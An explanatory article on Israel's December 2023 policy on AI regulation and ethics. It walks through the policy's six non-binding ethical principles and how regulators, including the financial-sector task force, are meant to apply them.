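# The ethical principles in Israel's December 2023 policy on AI regulation

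## What the policy is and what force its principles have

Israel's December 2023 policy on artificial intelligence regulation and ethics (the AI Policy) sets out how Israeli regulators should deal with AI in the private sector. It was the country's first policy on the subject. The Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology led the work and wrote the document with the Economic Law Department of the Ministry of Justice, after consulting other government departments, companies, academics and civil society organizations. The AI Policy is mainly for sectoral regulators, the public bodies that each supervise one field, such as banking or health. It recommends that they, and others who work with AI, take six ethical principles into account. The principles come, with some adjustments, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies.

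The policy's full text is in Hebrew. The English wording of the principles comes from the official summary, *Israel's Policy on Artificial Intelligence* (Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology, 2023), which concentrates on the recommendations. The reasoning behind them comes from the draft that the ministry released for public comment in 2022.

### From Resolution 212 to the minister's adoption

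The policy goes back to 1 August 2021, when the government passed Resolution 212, a package of measures for the high-tech industry. Its sixth section made the Minister of Innovation, Science and Technology responsible for leading government policy on AI, including regulation, data policy, ethics and civil international cooperation. According to the official partial translation, the Government of Israel's *Government Resolution No. 212* (2023), the minister had to draw up a national plan "taking into account legal and ethical principles accepted in the world". The government's only example was the principles the OECD adopted in 2019. The government also created an inter-ministerial team and gave it 180 days to submit recommendations.

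Orit Farkash-Hacohen, then the minister, signed the draft on 30 October 2022, fifteen months after the resolution. The later English summary dates its publication to 17 November 2022. Israel's Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology's *מדיניות רגולציה ואתיקה בתחום הבינה המלאכותית בישראל* (2022) (in English, "Regulation and ethics policy in the field of artificial intelligence in Israel") consists of a short statement of principles, explanatory notes and a long professional annex. In her covering letter, Farkash-Hacohen wrote that Israel had never before put government principles for AI to public comment. She credited Tom Dan of her ministry and Yosef Gedalyahu of the Ministry of Justice with coordinating the work. The explanatory notes give the reason for the policy: Israel had a leading technology industry but lagged well behind in government rules for AI, partly because it had no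 orderly policy on the matter.

A new government took office at the end of December 2022. On 24 February 2023 it passed Resolution 173, which set aside up to 500 million shekels for a second phase of the state's AI program. The resolution also concerns regulation. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the resolution's third section requires the ministry, with the backing of the Ministry of Justice, to set up a knowledge and coordination center for AI, which the AI Policy calls the Coordination Center.

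The new minister, Ofir Akunis, kept his predecessor's principles. A client update from the law firm AYR, *A final version has been published of the Israeli Government's document* (2023), described the final text as the draft's principles with "concrete and important additions".

Sources give three dates for the last step. Akunis endorsed the document on 13 December 2023, according to the IAPP. The two ministries published it on 17 December, as the legal information service DataGuidance reported in *Israel*. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, files its copy of the ministry's English summary under 18 December. The safest date to cite is 17 December. AGORA also labels the document "enacted", which fits a statute better than this text.

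### Responsible innovation

Both versions start from an idea the ministry calls "responsible innovation", but they explain it differently. In the 2022 draft, Farkash-Hacohen described it as a balance between the need to protect individuals from the harms of AI and the state's interest in promoting the technology and the industry that builds it, which implies that more of one can mean less of the other.

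In 2023 the ministry adopted the idea of responsible innovation, which treats innovation and ethics as "synergistic and mutually complementary", though it wrote that people often see them as opposed. Its aims under this heading were to increase the development and use of AI, lower regulatory barriers, provide greater legal certainty, reduce violations of fundamental rights, and respect ethics and the public interest.

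The claim is easy to accept in some cases but does not hold in all of them. Clear rules can help both a company that wants to invest and the people its product affects. But the ministry conceded that broad duties of explainability (being able to explain in understandable terms how a system works or why it reached a decision) might be technically complex and expensive and could hold back innovation. A regulator deciding how much explanation a bank owes a rejected borrower still has to weigh the benefits of explanation against these drawbacks, so the older word describes the job better.

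### Two lists of six

The AI Policy contains two lists of six principles, and it is easy to mix them up.

The ethical principles concern AI itself and how people should develop and use it:

- growth, sustainable development and Israeli leadership in innovation
- human-centric AI
- equality and non-discrimination
- transparency and explainability
- reliability, robustness, security and safety
- accountability

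The regulatory principles concern the making of rules about AI:

- leaving regulation to sectoral regulators in preference to broad horizontal legislation (one law that covers AI in every field)
- consistency with the approaches of leading countries and international organizations
- a risk-based approach, which makes rules stricter where a use of AI can do more harm, after weighing its benefits
- step-by-step development and regulatory experiments
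- soft regulation, meaning tools short of binding rules
- cooperation with experts and stakeholders

A bank's compliance officer can check a credit-scoring system against the policy's ethical principles. The policy's second list of principles is of little use for this, because it is a guide for the official who supervises the bank. A claim that a product or company "follows the six principles" of the Israeli policy can therefore only refer to the ethical principles.

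The lists overlap in one place. Under soft regulation, the ministry named non-binding ethical principles among the tools a regulator should consider, along with standards, voluntary recommendations and self-regulation. The ethical principles are therefore an example of what the regulatory principles recommend, and they are non-binding because of the policy's general approach.

Some early commentators also separated the ethical principles from the regulatory outline. In *חוות דעת למשרד המדע בנושא בינה מלאכותית*, the Israel Democracy Institute's opinion on the 2022 draft, Shwartz Altshuler, Freiman and colleagues chose not to discuss the principles in depth and wrote mainly about the outline.

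### What "non-binding" means here

The ministry wrote that the ethical principles "should not be construed as legally binding to regulators or organizations" and should not serve as a tool for legal interpretation.

The first half of that sentence means that a company does not break the law merely by departing from a principle, and that a regulator who drafts a rule without regard to the principles breaches no legal duty that they create. The second half means that the ministries did not intend the principles to be used to interpret statutes. Lawyers sometimes cite a non-binding text of this kind when they argue about what an unclear statute means, and the text can then affect a judgment. The principles serve only as considerations for people who develop or use AI and for officials who write rules about it.

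Binding law already covers much of what the principles address. The ministry listed contract, tort, consumer protection and privacy law, along with sector-specific rules in fields such as medical diagnosis, vehicle safety, banking and insurance. A lender whose system discriminates unlawfully is liable under the relevant statute, whatever the legal status of the equality principle. A regulator can also turn the substance of a principle into a binding rule if the legislation governing its field gives it the power to do so. The rule's legal force then comes from that legislation, not from the AI Policy.

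The 2022 draft gave three reasons for having non-binding principles: they supply a shared language, connect values, technology and law, and help to keep regulation coherent. According to the draft's explanatory notes, the principles would leave the existing legal framework in place and serve as a basis for common discussion, guidance and coordination. The notes also explain the choice of the OECD's text. Developed countries with different legal and economic systems had already agreed on it, so it gave Israel common ground with them and a starting point for policy at home.

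Coherence is probably the most important of the three reasons in practice. If each regulator makes its own rules and no general AI law applies to them all, the banking supervisor and the Ministry of Health could easily define "transparency" differently. A common list of principles does not prevent this, but it gives both a shared starting point.

The IAPP doubted that this would be enough. It expected some regulators to avoid enforcement work on AI because no statute gives them specific authority to enforce such guidance. It thought government policy would probably have only a marginal effect, and that the main pressure on Israeli companies to behave responsibly would come from the contracts their foreign customers require. This forecast concerns how much regulators and companies will do with the principles, and there is no real dispute about the legal position itself.

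### The private sector only

The AI Policy covers AI in the private sector. It applies to the whole life of a system, from development onward, but focuses mainly on use and deployment. The ministry left for future work the implications of foundation models (large general-purpose models on which companies build other products) and of the most advanced AI.

The policy also left out the government's own use of AI. The ministry wrote that some parts of the policy could apply directly to public bodies, but that the document did not fully discuss the changes this would need, and that the government was developing its public-sector policy separately. This division goes back to Resolution 212, in which the government asked for recommendations on AI in the civil public sector in cooperation with the state's digital agency. The resolution did not change the powers of the Ministry of Defense.

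The Israel Tech Policy Institute's *Israel's New AI Policy* criticized the recommendations for leaving out the public sector, where the use of AI "may have far-reaching consequences". The objection is serious because people can often switch banks but cannot choose another tax authority or police force. According to the policy, as the institute also reports, a separate government committee is working on recommendations for the public service. The omission was therefore not an oversight, but a citizen who wants to know which ethical principles a ministry should follow in the meantime can use the six principles at most as an analogy.

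### The government decision that Akunis promised

When Akunis adopted the policy, he said he intended to promote a government decision under which the government as a whole would adopt the policy and direct regulators to follow it. His statement appeared in the ministry's press release, which the science news site Hayadan carried as *Israel adopts international principles for innovation and responsible use of artificial intelligence*.

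The step mattered because the banking supervisor, the Ministry of Health and the consumer protection authority would all have to apply the policy but do not report to the Minister of Innovation. Akunis could adopt the policy as minister, under the mandate of Resolution 212, but a resolution of the whole government would have carried more weight with these bodies than another minister's policy paper. Such a resolution would not by itself have made the ethical principles legally binding on companies.

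The Israel Tech Policy Institute noted in its review that the government had yet to approve a decision on the principles. In November 2024, the State Comptroller of Israel also reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), based on an audit from June 2023 to March 2024, that the government had not approved the principles the two ministries had developed. This left "crucial elements unanchored in legislation or sectoral regulation". The Comptroller recommended that the ministries update the principles to reflect technical progress and an international treaty on AI, then submit them to the government for approval. He also told the ministries to assess whether Israel needed European-style legislation or more rules for particular sectors.

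Nevertheless, in April 2025 the Israel Innovation Authority's *National Program for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still cited the ministries' document as the expression of Israel's regulatory approach to AI. It also included a commitment to build the country's regulatory framework in accordance with that document.

The center of AI policy has since moved to the Prime Minister's Office, where the government set up a National AI Directorate in September 2025 through Resolution 3375. Galperin's *Implementing AI in the Israeli Public Service from a Comparative Perspective* calls this a considerably belated move to join other OECD countries, most of which already had dedicated bodies for their AI strategies. On 16 June 2026 the government approved a national program that the Directorate had prepared. Israel National News' *Govt. approves National Artificial Intelligence Program* (2026) lists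 eight key provisions, including computing infrastructure, a quantum computer, workforce training and AI in public services. None of the eight adopts the 2023 policy or its ethical principles. As listed, the provision on public services concerns shorter waiting times and more efficient ministries, and sets no ethical standard for the state's own use of AI.

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that the government passed the decision Akunis promised, or that a minister has withdrawn or replaced the policy. The OECD's online catalogue of national AI policies still lists it, under the Hebrew title *עקרונות, מדיניות, רגולציה ואתיקה בתחום הבינה המלאכותית 2023*, though a listing is weak evidence of the policy's standing. Because its principles were never binding, the document is more accurately described as a ministerial policy that remains in place without the full government's endorsement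 than as a policy "in force".

It is less clear who would now revise the AI Policy. Resolution 212 gave the Minister of Innovation the lead on AI regulation, and the policy makes the Coordination Center responsible for updates. But the national program now comes from the Prime Minister's Office. A regulator who relies on the principles should check for new guidance from both the Ministry of Innovation and the Prime Minister's Office.

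## What each of the six principles asks for

The six ethical principles respond to seven problems that Israel's Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology saw in the private sector's use of AI. The ministry listed them in the AI Policy as "challenges" because it wanted policy-makers to consider the benefits of AI systems along with the risks. The challenges do not match the principles one to one.

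| Challenge | Principle that deals with it |
|---|---|
| Discrimination | Equality and non-discrimination |
| Human oversight | None of its own; the 2022 draft links it to accountability |
| Explainability | Transparency and explainability |
| Disclosing AI interactions | Transparency and explainability |
| Reliability, robustness, security and safety | Reliability, robustness, security and safety |
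| Accountability and legal liability | Accountability, which leaves legal liability open |
| Privacy | Human-centric AI |

The principle on growth is missing from the table because it answers none of the seven challenges.

The professional annex to the 2022 draft explains the principles most fully, on pages 102 to 109, but it explains the draft's wording, some of which differs from the 2023 English text. A difference may be a change of policy or a result of translating and shortening the text, so anyone whose argument depends on a particular phrase should check it in the full Hebrew policy.

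In the annex, the ministry wrote that how all six principles apply depends on the context and on accepted risk management methods. A shop that uses AI to suggest shoes therefore has much less to do under them than a hospital that uses AI to read scans.

### Growth, sustainable development and Israeli leadership in innovation

The 2023 text presents trustworthy AI as a way to promote growth, sustainable development and the well-being of society, and to strengthen Israel's leading position in AI innovation. In the annex, the ministry tied this principle to the goals of Resolution 212. It argued that AI could greatly benefit people's welfare and fields such as public health, and that Israel should preserve its technological strength in a global market. It added that this should happen within an ethical framework and that the principle's connection to the other five is important.

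The Israel Tech Policy Institute objected that some of the principles are closer to goals than to ethics, and gave this one as its example. Cahane, in an English commentary on the 2022 draft, found that the principle combines beneficence (the duty to do good), which appears in many AI ethics documents, with the strategic aim of leading the field.

The objection is right about the strategic aim. A hospital that buys a foreign diagnostic system because it makes fewer mistakes does not advance Israeli leadership in AI, but nobody would call the purchase unethical. Social well-being is a more ordinary ethical concern, though it is worded so generally that it would be hard to show that a company had failed to promote it.

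Even so, regulators can use one idea in the annex under this heading. The ministry called for a balanced view of risks and benefits, measured against the existing social and technological situation. For a diagnostic system, this means comparing its mistakes with those doctors make now. A regulator who counts only the system's errors could keep out a product that would leave patients better off. Neither the annex nor the English summary ranks the principles, so when growth conflicts with, say, equality, a regulator has to decide case by case.

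### Human-centric AI

Under this principle, anyone who develops or uses AI should respect fundamental rights, public interests and the rule of law. It names human dignity and privacy in particular. The 2022 wording is almost identical.

According to the annex, the principle states starting points that Israel shares with other developed countries. The ministry was concerned that people who rely on complex calculations for a decision or a forecast might lose sight of the values at stake. The principle reminds developers and users of existing rights without creating new ones, and it carries more weight where the risk is higher. Cahane noted that the draft also contains no outright bans on particular uses of AI.

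The policy names dignity because it is a foundation of human rights in Israeli law, and the ministry also used it to express a person's autonomy and will. The annex quotes a more concrete list of rights from an earlier national committee on AI ethics: bodily integrity, privacy, autonomy (including protection from unfair influence on a person's behavior), and civil and political rights such as freedom of expression. This list is probably the most useful checklist for a company that wants to know which rights its product might affect.

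A fully automated system can comply with the "human-centric" principle, which does not require a human to make the decisions. Akunis's statement on adopting the policy, carried by Hayadan, could suggest otherwise, because he spoke of keeping the person at the center of decision-making.

Privacy is one of the seven challenges but has no principle of its own. Some summaries wrongly give it one. Spokes Wiki's *Israel AI Regulation Overview*, for example, lists privacy as one of the six principles in place of growth. An auditor who works from the six headings alone could skip privacy altogether.

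The ministry explained in the annex that it named privacy because AI often depends on collecting and processing large amounts of data, and because organizations use personal information to make decisions about people. It described the accepted ethical approach as collecting less identifiable information, treating sensitive information differently, and collecting data with consent and for a defined purpose.

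AI makes privacy harder to protect. A developer may want to train a system on personal information that someone collected for another purpose. Training also needs large amounts of historical data, which privacy rules may require an organization to delete after a time. In the AI Policy, the ministry asked whether people should be able to correct the information held about them or object to its further use, and whether rules should limit the re-identification of anonymized data. The answers have to come from privacy law and the authority that enforces it, because the human-centric principle does not provide them.

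### Equality and non-discrimination

Under the 2023 text, people who develop or use AI should consider the risk that a system will be biased or will discriminate against a person or a group. They should also keep in mind "AI's potential to promote equality". A system trained on data from a biased past can repeat that bias on a large scale. Removing a sensitive characteristic such as ethnicity from the data may not help, because another variable can stand in for it. The ministry's example was a postal code, which can reveal a person's ethnic group or economic position.

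The annex adds a third source of bias, the professional field itself. If experts in a field have long made biased judgments, a system that learns from their work can learn that bias.

The ministry wrote that it wanted to make the people involved aware that AI raises the risk of discrimination. It did not intend to define exactly how the right to equality or the ban on discrimination applies. How far the right to equality extends depends partly on the type of use and how sensitive it is. A company therefore needs the discrimination statutes and case law, rather than this principle, to find out whether a particular difference in treatment is unlawful.

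The annex is more practical about what to check. Organizations should manage the risk of bias throughout a system's life, in the following stages:

- when they collect the data and prepare it for use
- when they build and train the model and carry out evaluation
- when they put the system into use, by examining its effect on individuals and groups

The ministry also distinguished visible bias from hidden bias. An organization can find visible bias by inspecting its data, for example when a training set includes hardly any women. Hidden bias requires controls and tests, since a proxy may look harmless until someone compares results across groups. The checks during use also matter because a model that performed well in development may later be used on a different population.

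The 2023 principle adds a reference to AI's potential to promote equality, though the draft's summary of the challenges had already mentioned that AI might reduce discrimination caused by human bias. The English text of 2023 leaves out the draft's instruction to developers and users to take into account "the need for equality and diversity". The newer version thus treats equality mainly as a matter of managing risk. It also gives a company an argument that the draft's principle did not spell out, namely that its system, though imperfect, discriminates less than the people who made the decisions before. A company that makes this argument should have to support the comparison with evidence.

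### Transparency and explainability

This is the most detailed of the six principles. "To the extent possible and in appropriate cases", people should receive:

- notice that they are interacting with an AI system
- notice that an organization is using an AI system to make recommendations or decisions involving them
- an understandable explanation of such a recommendation or decision

A customer who chats with an automated agent needs the first kind of notice. A job applicant needs the second, because they may never interact with the system that sorts the applications. The ministry was especially concerned about vulnerable groups and people with little digital experience, and it noted that some organizations may want to hide their use of AI.

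An organization deciding what to tell people should consider the impact of the recommendation or decision, intellectual property protections and the limits of the technology. These factors apply along with the opening qualification, so the principle leaves a lot of room for judgment. The text gives little support for citing trade secrets in response to every request for an explanation, because intellectual property is only one factor to weigh, and a decision with serious consequences for someone calls for a better answer.

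What counts as an explanation? The annex takes three alternative forms from the OECD's background work on its own principles:

| Form of explanation | What a rejected job applicant might hear |
|---|---|
| The main factors, in order of importance | The system gave most weight to experience, then to test results, then to languages |
| The decisive factors | The application failed because it showed no professional license |
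| Two similar cases with different outcomes | Another applicant had almost the same record but a higher test result, and went through |

The job applicant example shows that the three forms serve different purposes. The first gives a general picture of how the system weighs different factors, but the applicant may still not know what went wrong. The second is more useful to someone who wants to correct a mistake or try again. The third can expose arbitrary treatment, but it uses another person's file, which raises a privacy problem. None of them requires the company to publish its model, which weakens the intellectual property objection.

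The ministry noted in the annex that more accurate systems are sometimes harder to explain, and it recommended weighing the benefits of explanation against its drawbacks in light of how sensitive the decision is. Even experts may be unable to reconstruct how a "black box" system reached a result. Organizations should still take reasonable steps, in line with practice in their field, so that someone can trace the reasons for a decision afterwards.

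The annex also applies the principle to dealings between companies. A business that buys an AI system often knows much less about it than the developer does, which limits what it can explain to its own customers. With better information from the developer, the buyer can meet its own duties, negotiate over who bears which risks, and monitor the system in use. The buyer should therefore agree with the developer, before signing the contract, on what information it will receive.

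The three-part list and the intellectual property factor were new in 2023. In the 2022 draft, the ministry only told developers and users to take into account the need to inform people and to explain. The 2023 text is clearer about what a person should receive, but narrower in some respects. The draft covered anyone "affected" by a system's operation, while the 2023 list covers people who interact with a system or whom a recommendation or decision involves. The draft principle also mentioned explaining how the system operated, as an alternative to explaining its decision. The English version of the 2023 principle mentions only recommendations and decisions, although the ministry's definition of explainability elsewhere in the summary still includes how the system operated.

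The ministry warned that hidden use of AI could spread fake news and disinformation, but the principle seems not to cover this part of the disclosure challenge. Someone who reads an AI-generated article is not obviously interacting with an AI system, and no one has made a decision about the reader. A regulator who wants labels on AI-generated content would have trouble finding that requirement in the three-part list.

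### Reliability, robustness, security and safety

People responsible for AI systems should take suitable measures, in line with generally accepted professional standards of risk management, to reduce safety and cyber risks throughout a system's life. The principle covers technical faults and deliberate attacks, including attempts to manipulate a system's training data.

The ministry accepted that developers usually have their own reasons to prevent such failures, since customers avoid products that break. It thought additional regulation might still be justified in some cases. In the draft, it gave the example of negative externalities, meaning harm to people who neither make nor use the system. A pedestrian, for example, did not choose the software in a passing car and has no contract with its maker.

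The annex uses cars to explain what AI changes. The safety of a purely mechanical product depends on its physical parts. Once a manufacturer adds computing, the product can also fail because of a software fault or an attack, and a system that continues to learn may behave differently after it leaves the factory. Testing it once before sale is not enough. The ministry recommended that the parties who use a system share information about its safety features, and that developers document their work so others can examine it later. These records also help with the other principles, since a complaint about discrimination is difficult to investigate if nobody recorded how the developer trained and tested the model.

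The most important difference between the two versions is in this principle. In 2022, the ministry said that AI systems should function properly and pose no unreasonable safety risk in normal use, foreseeable use, misuse or other adverse conditions, and it also set out a method. The 2023 English summary contains only the method, which is to take suitable measures in line with professional standards.

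A developer could follow every accepted procedure and still sell a system that becomes dangerous when a customer misuses it in a predictable way. That system would not meet the draft's wording, but the developer would have a reasonable defense under the 2023 English wording, unless professional standards require attention to misuse.

The ministry probably did not mean to drop the standard. Its December 2023 announcement, in the version Hayadan published, still describes the principle as developing reliable and safe systems that operate "without unreasonable safety risk". The full Hebrew text may therefore still contain the standard, and the omission may be due to shortening. A careful developer would plan for foreseeable misuse in any case.

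### Accountability

Under the last principle, the people who develop, operate or use AI should answer for whether their systems work properly and for following the other five principles. They should also adopt generally accepted approaches to risk management. The ministry's draft had asked them only to consider such approaches and the technology available. The 2023 wording, at least in English, no longer mentions the available technology.

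Legal and moral responsibility for a harmful act usually falls on a person, but an AI system can act with some independence and in ways that are hard to predict. The ministry answered in the annex that a human is responsible for AI systems by default because people create them. A company cannot excuse a harmful result by saying that the algorithm decided.

Under another rule in the annex, whoever creates a risk should deal with it and take responsibility for it, without shifting it onto others. The ministry limited this duty to reasonable measures and reasonably foreseeable results, given the state of the technology. Where relevant, an independent body should be able to check how an organization developed and used its system. The ministry also suggested that organizations assess risks regularly and, in the draft, that they name a person to handle AI risks.

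The principle does not divide responsibility among the developer, the operator and the user. If a clinic uses a diagnostic system on a type of patient the developer never tested it on, the clinic and the developer have both arguably fallen short, and the principle offers no way to divide the blame between them. According to the annex, the responsible party "may be" the developer or the operator. The ministry also asked whether liability should depend on negligence or apply without fault, but the principle leaves this open. Companies would do well to divide these responsibilities by contract in advance.

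Human oversight has no principle of its own and is covered under accountability. In the annex, the ministry wrote only that accountability also makes human involvement possible. The two are loosely connected, because a company can be accountable for a system that runs without human review, and a reviewer who approves every result adds little accountability.

In the ministry's view, a person who supervises an AI system or hears appeals against its decisions can catch errors, make the process more legitimate and reduce the harm to the dignity of those it affects. But human involvement can also be ineffective or even harmful, and much of the value of AI comes from automation. The AI Policy therefore concludes that it is "not always possible or even desirable to mandate human oversight", and leaves regulators to decide when to require a human and how to divide the work between the human and the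 system. Anyone who wants a human to reconsider an automated decision needs a law, a sector's rules or a contract that provides for it, because the six principles do not.

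## How a regulator is meant to apply the principles, and what has been done

The AI Policy contains no numbered procedure, but its regulatory principles and recommendations add up to one. A regulator who followed them would:

1. map how the companies it supervises use AI
2. check what existing law already covers
3. weigh the risks of each use against its benefits
4. choose the lightest tool that deals with the risk
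5. align any new rule with those of leading countries
6. consult people who know the technology and people it affects
7. coordinate with other regulators and review the result

The ethical principles matter most at the third step. In the annex to the 2022 draft, Israel's Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology wrote that the principles help organizations identify the common kinds of risk. The principles do not give regulators a threshold for how much risk is too much.

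### Mapping, existing law and risk

The ministry wanted regulators to take "immediate measures" to map the actual uses of AI in their fields and the challenges and risks of those uses. It stressed in the annex that mapping is not a call for intervention. Where the law allows, regulators could publish their findings or share them with the Coordination Center, which could then build a picture of the whole economy.

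The next step is to compare the findings with existing law. The ministry saw a possible need to intervene when existing rules do not fully capture the effects of a new technology, or when applying those rules leads to a socially undesirable result. If neither is the case, the regulator can stop there.

On risk, the annex contrasts a system that recommends films or songs with one that makes a medical diagnosis or a credit decision. A bad film recommendation does little harm compared with a wrong diagnosis, which can be fatal. Risk can vary as much between uses within a single field, so the regulator should assess the particular use rather than the technology itself. For technical faults and attacks, the ministry listed the factors to weigh: how exposed the system is, how likely a failure is and what would follow, whether developers already have a commercial reason to prevent it, and what compliance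 would cost.

The ministry proposed common criteria for sorting AI systems but left each regulator to decide when those criteria justify intervention. Regulators who agree on all the facts about a system could therefore still disagree on whether it is high-risk.

### Choosing the tool

The annex describes four basic responses to a new technology, taken from an American law review article by Eric Biber and colleagues. The examples in the table are invented.

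| Response | What a regulator might do about chatbots that give investment advice |
|---|---|
| Block it | Forbid them, through a new rule or a reading of an old one |
| Let it pass | Leave them alone, having found no interest that justifies intervention |
| Apply old rules | Hold them to the duties of human advisers |
| Write new rules | Create a separate set of duties for automated advice |

The ministry preferred methods that combine these responses, such as voluntary standards and self-regulation. It added that the greater the risk, the more careful a regulator should be with soft tools. Where a binding rule is necessary, the ministry favored regulations and procedures over primary legislation because they are easier to change. It also preferred that the rule's wording not depend on one type of technology.

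Under self-regulation, an industry writes its own rules and shows that it follows them. The regulator may enforce those rules or leave enforcement to the companies. According to the annex, self-regulation generally suits cases where the regulator trusts the companies, where the rules are tailored to a particular company and, above all, where the risks are limited. Companies know their systems better than the regulator does, and the prospect of state regulation gives them a reason to act responsibly.

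Under self-regulation, an industry's rules may protect fundamental rights less well than public rules would, and perhaps nobody outside the industry will enforce them. Large companies can also write a standard that smaller competitors cannot afford to meet. The ministry therefore told regulators to monitor how self-regulation works and to step in if it does not protect people adequately.

A regulatory sandbox suits cases where existing rules block a product that may be safe. The regulator relaxes the rules for a limited time and on a limited scale, and learns from the trial. In a "reverse sandbox", the regulator adds temporary conditions in a market with few or no rules, and holds off on a rigid permanent restriction while it studies the technology. The ministry thought this could be useful for AI because earlier rules often do not cover its risks to fundamental rights. But the regulator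 needs legal authority to impose the conditions, which it may not have in an unregulated market.

### Foreign rules, consultation and review

The ministry advised regulators to follow foreign rules rather than write ones unique to Israel, except in unusual cases. The Israeli market is small, so a foreign developer may decide that a special Israeli requirement is not worth meeting, and Israeli companies often build for export anyway. When leading countries disagree, the regulator has to choose among their approaches.

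Consultation is partly a way for regulators to get information. Companies treat what they know as trade secrets, and regulators may struggle to understand technical material even when they obtain it. The ministry wanted regulators to consult industry, especially small companies and start-ups, as well as academics, civil society and the public. It also wanted regulators to build enough expertise to form an independent view, so that they would not depend on the companies they supervise.

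Regulators should then review their rules often. According to the annex, a technology is easiest to regulate when it is new, but its harmful effects may not be visible yet. By the time they are, the market may have adapted to the technology.

### A constructed example: the lender and the postcode

Suppose a lender uses an AI model to decide loan applications from two areas, with 1,000 applicants in each. The lender tests the model with and without the applicant's postcode.

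| | With postcode | Without postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in the first area | 600 | 600 |
| Approved in the second area | 420 | 510 |
| Ratio of approval rates | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Default rate among approved borrowers | 4% | 4.5% |
| Number of defaults | about 41 | about 50 |

Removing the postcode adds 90 loans and about nine defaults. If the other 1,020 borrowers are the same people in both tests, about 81 of the 90 additional borrowers repay.

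Under the equality principle, the lender should consider the risk of bias, and these figures give it good reason to. The gap in approvals falls from 180 to 90 without the postcode, so the postcode accounts for half of it. The rest may reflect real differences in income and debt between the areas, so the figures do not prove unlawful discrimination. But it may also reflect another variable that stands in for the area. The lender should compare applicants with similar finances to find out.

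The principle does not establish whether 0.85 is good enough, or how many extra defaults a lender should accept for a fairer result. Binding law may settle part of the question. If the postcode stands in for a characteristic that the credit data law forbids the lender to consider, the lender cannot justify using it by pointing to the lower default rate.

Under the transparency principle, the lender should tell applicants that it uses AI and, where appropriate, explain a refusal. If the postcode was decisive, an honest explanation has to mention it. But individual explanations will not reveal the gap in approval rates between areas, because each applicant learns only about their own case, and the principle does not require the lender to publish those rates.

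Accountability means that the lender is responsible for its choice of model, even if it bought the model from someone else. It should record both tests and its reasons, and repeat the tests as its applicants change. The principles don't determine which model it should choose, so two careful lenders could disagree about whether to keep the postcode and both claim to have followed them. A banking supervisor that wants all lenders to make the same choice has to set the threshold itself.

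The example also casts doubt on one of the annex's arguments for self-regulation, that developers of credit systems want to avoid discrimination so that lenders will use their products. In the example, using the discriminatory variable reduces defaults, which may be why lenders buy the system.

### The finance task force

The fullest attempt to work out rules for one field is in finance. Israel's Ministry of Justice, in *A new inter-ministerial team is exploring the use of artificial intelligence* (2023), announced a task force on 12 March 2023, nine months before the AI Policy came out, so the policy did not create it. Its members came from the Ministries of Justice and Finance, the Competition Authority and the regulators of banking, securities and insurance.

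The task force released an interim report on 5 November 2024 and invited comments until 15 December. Its final report, *בינה מלאכותית בסקטור הפיננסי* (2025) ("Artificial intelligence in the financial sector"), followed in late December 2025. The law firm Barnea Jaffa Lande summarised the final report in *AI Use in the Financial Sector*. The summary's list of actions for companies is nearly the same as the one the firm drew from the interim report, so the consultation seems to have left the general direction unchanged.

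In the final report's preface, the task force called its work a direct continuation of the AI Policy's recommendations for sectoral, flexible and soft regulation consistent with that of leading countries. It did not cite the six ethical principles there or in the executive summary. Its own nine guiding principles mostly concern how to regulate, so they are closer to the policy's regulatory principles than to its ethical ones. The chapters on explanation, human involvement, disclosure, discrimination and responsibility address many of the same subjects as the ethical principles, but this overlap does not prove that the task force applied them.

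On explanation, the task force distinguished between explaining how a system works in general and explaining a particular decision. It wanted financial institutions to understand their systems, but opposed a duty to explain every decision. Whether a customer should get an individual explanation depends on:

- whether the law already requires reasons
- how important the decision is
- how large a part AI played in it

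Explaining refusals matters more than explaining approvals, since customers rarely contest a loan they received. The task force also accepted partial explanations in some cases, and substitutes for explanation such as close monitoring of the system's results.

Barnea Jaffa Lande's summary is stricter than the report, because it describes an individual explanation as required whenever AI is a material component of the decision. In the report, a material role is necessary for the duty but not sufficient. The regulators' joint notice confirms that the duty would depend on the circumstances, apply to high-risk systems, and arise only when there is no adequate substitute for an explanation. The substitutes are the weakest part of the recommendation. Monitoring, for example, may help a bank catch errors, but it does not tell a rejected borrower what went wrong.

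The task force would likewise require a person to take part in real time only if the decision is high-risk and important to the individual, the technology plays a significant part, and no adequate substitute exists. In other cases a person could review the decision afterwards, for example on appeal. Institutions would not have to offer a human alternative, but they should tell customers if they have one. People should also supervise the system's overall performance.

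On discrimination, the task force took as its starting point that existing prohibitions apply whatever technology an institution uses. It recommended using representative data, checking systems throughout their life, and testing whether people with similar data but from different groups get different results. These tests could expose a problem like the hypothetical lender's even if the model looked neutral. The executive summary gives no ratio at which a difference becomes unacceptable, so the lender would still have no threshold to apply.

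The recommendation on disclosure changed little between the interim and final reports. law.co.il's *Public Consultation on the Use of AI in the Financial Sector* (2024) describes an interim recommendation to tell consumers about AI that substantially affects them, and about possible alternatives, unless the use is obvious. The final report keeps the exception for obvious use, and the task force wanted to reconsider the general duty to notify once the technology is established.

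The report is clearest on responsibility. It goes further than the AI Policy, whose accountability principle leaves open who is responsible to the customer. The supervised institution remains responsible to its customers even if an outside company built the system, and it generally may not exclude or limit that responsibility. It can seek compensation from the supplier under their contract.

These are still recommendations. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial Sector* (2025), a catalogue entry on the interim report, lists the initiative as non-binding. Barnea Jaffa Lande expected the regulators to put at least some of the final recommendations into binding directives. Until they do, a bank's duties come from the law and directives that already apply to it.

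### Securities, banking and privacy

The Israel Securities Authority already had a directive on online investment services before the final report. According to the task force, the directive covers the use of AI from the first questions about a client's needs to the ongoing service, and deals with skill, controls, responsibility, explanations to clients and human involvement. These subjects overlap with the ethical principles, but unlike the principles, the directive is backed by a regulator with power over license holders. The task force suggested adding a chapter on current AI technology and considering rules for chatbots.

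The banking supervisor is at an earlier stage. The Bank of Israel's *שימוש ב-AI* ("The use of AI"), part of its survey of the banking system in 2025, describes the first trials and early adoption of AI in Israeli banks during 2024 and 2025. The supervisor expected use to expand and judged that it was time to examine how banks govern their AI systems. This is closer to the mapping step in the policy's procedure than to a new rule.

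The Privacy Protection Authority enforces the law on personal information. Its earlier position, recorded in the 2022 annex, was that organizations collecting information through bots must give people the details that the Privacy Protection Law requires. The Authority also said that they should explain how an automated system works when the explanation is relevant to consent and is legally, technically and commercially possible.

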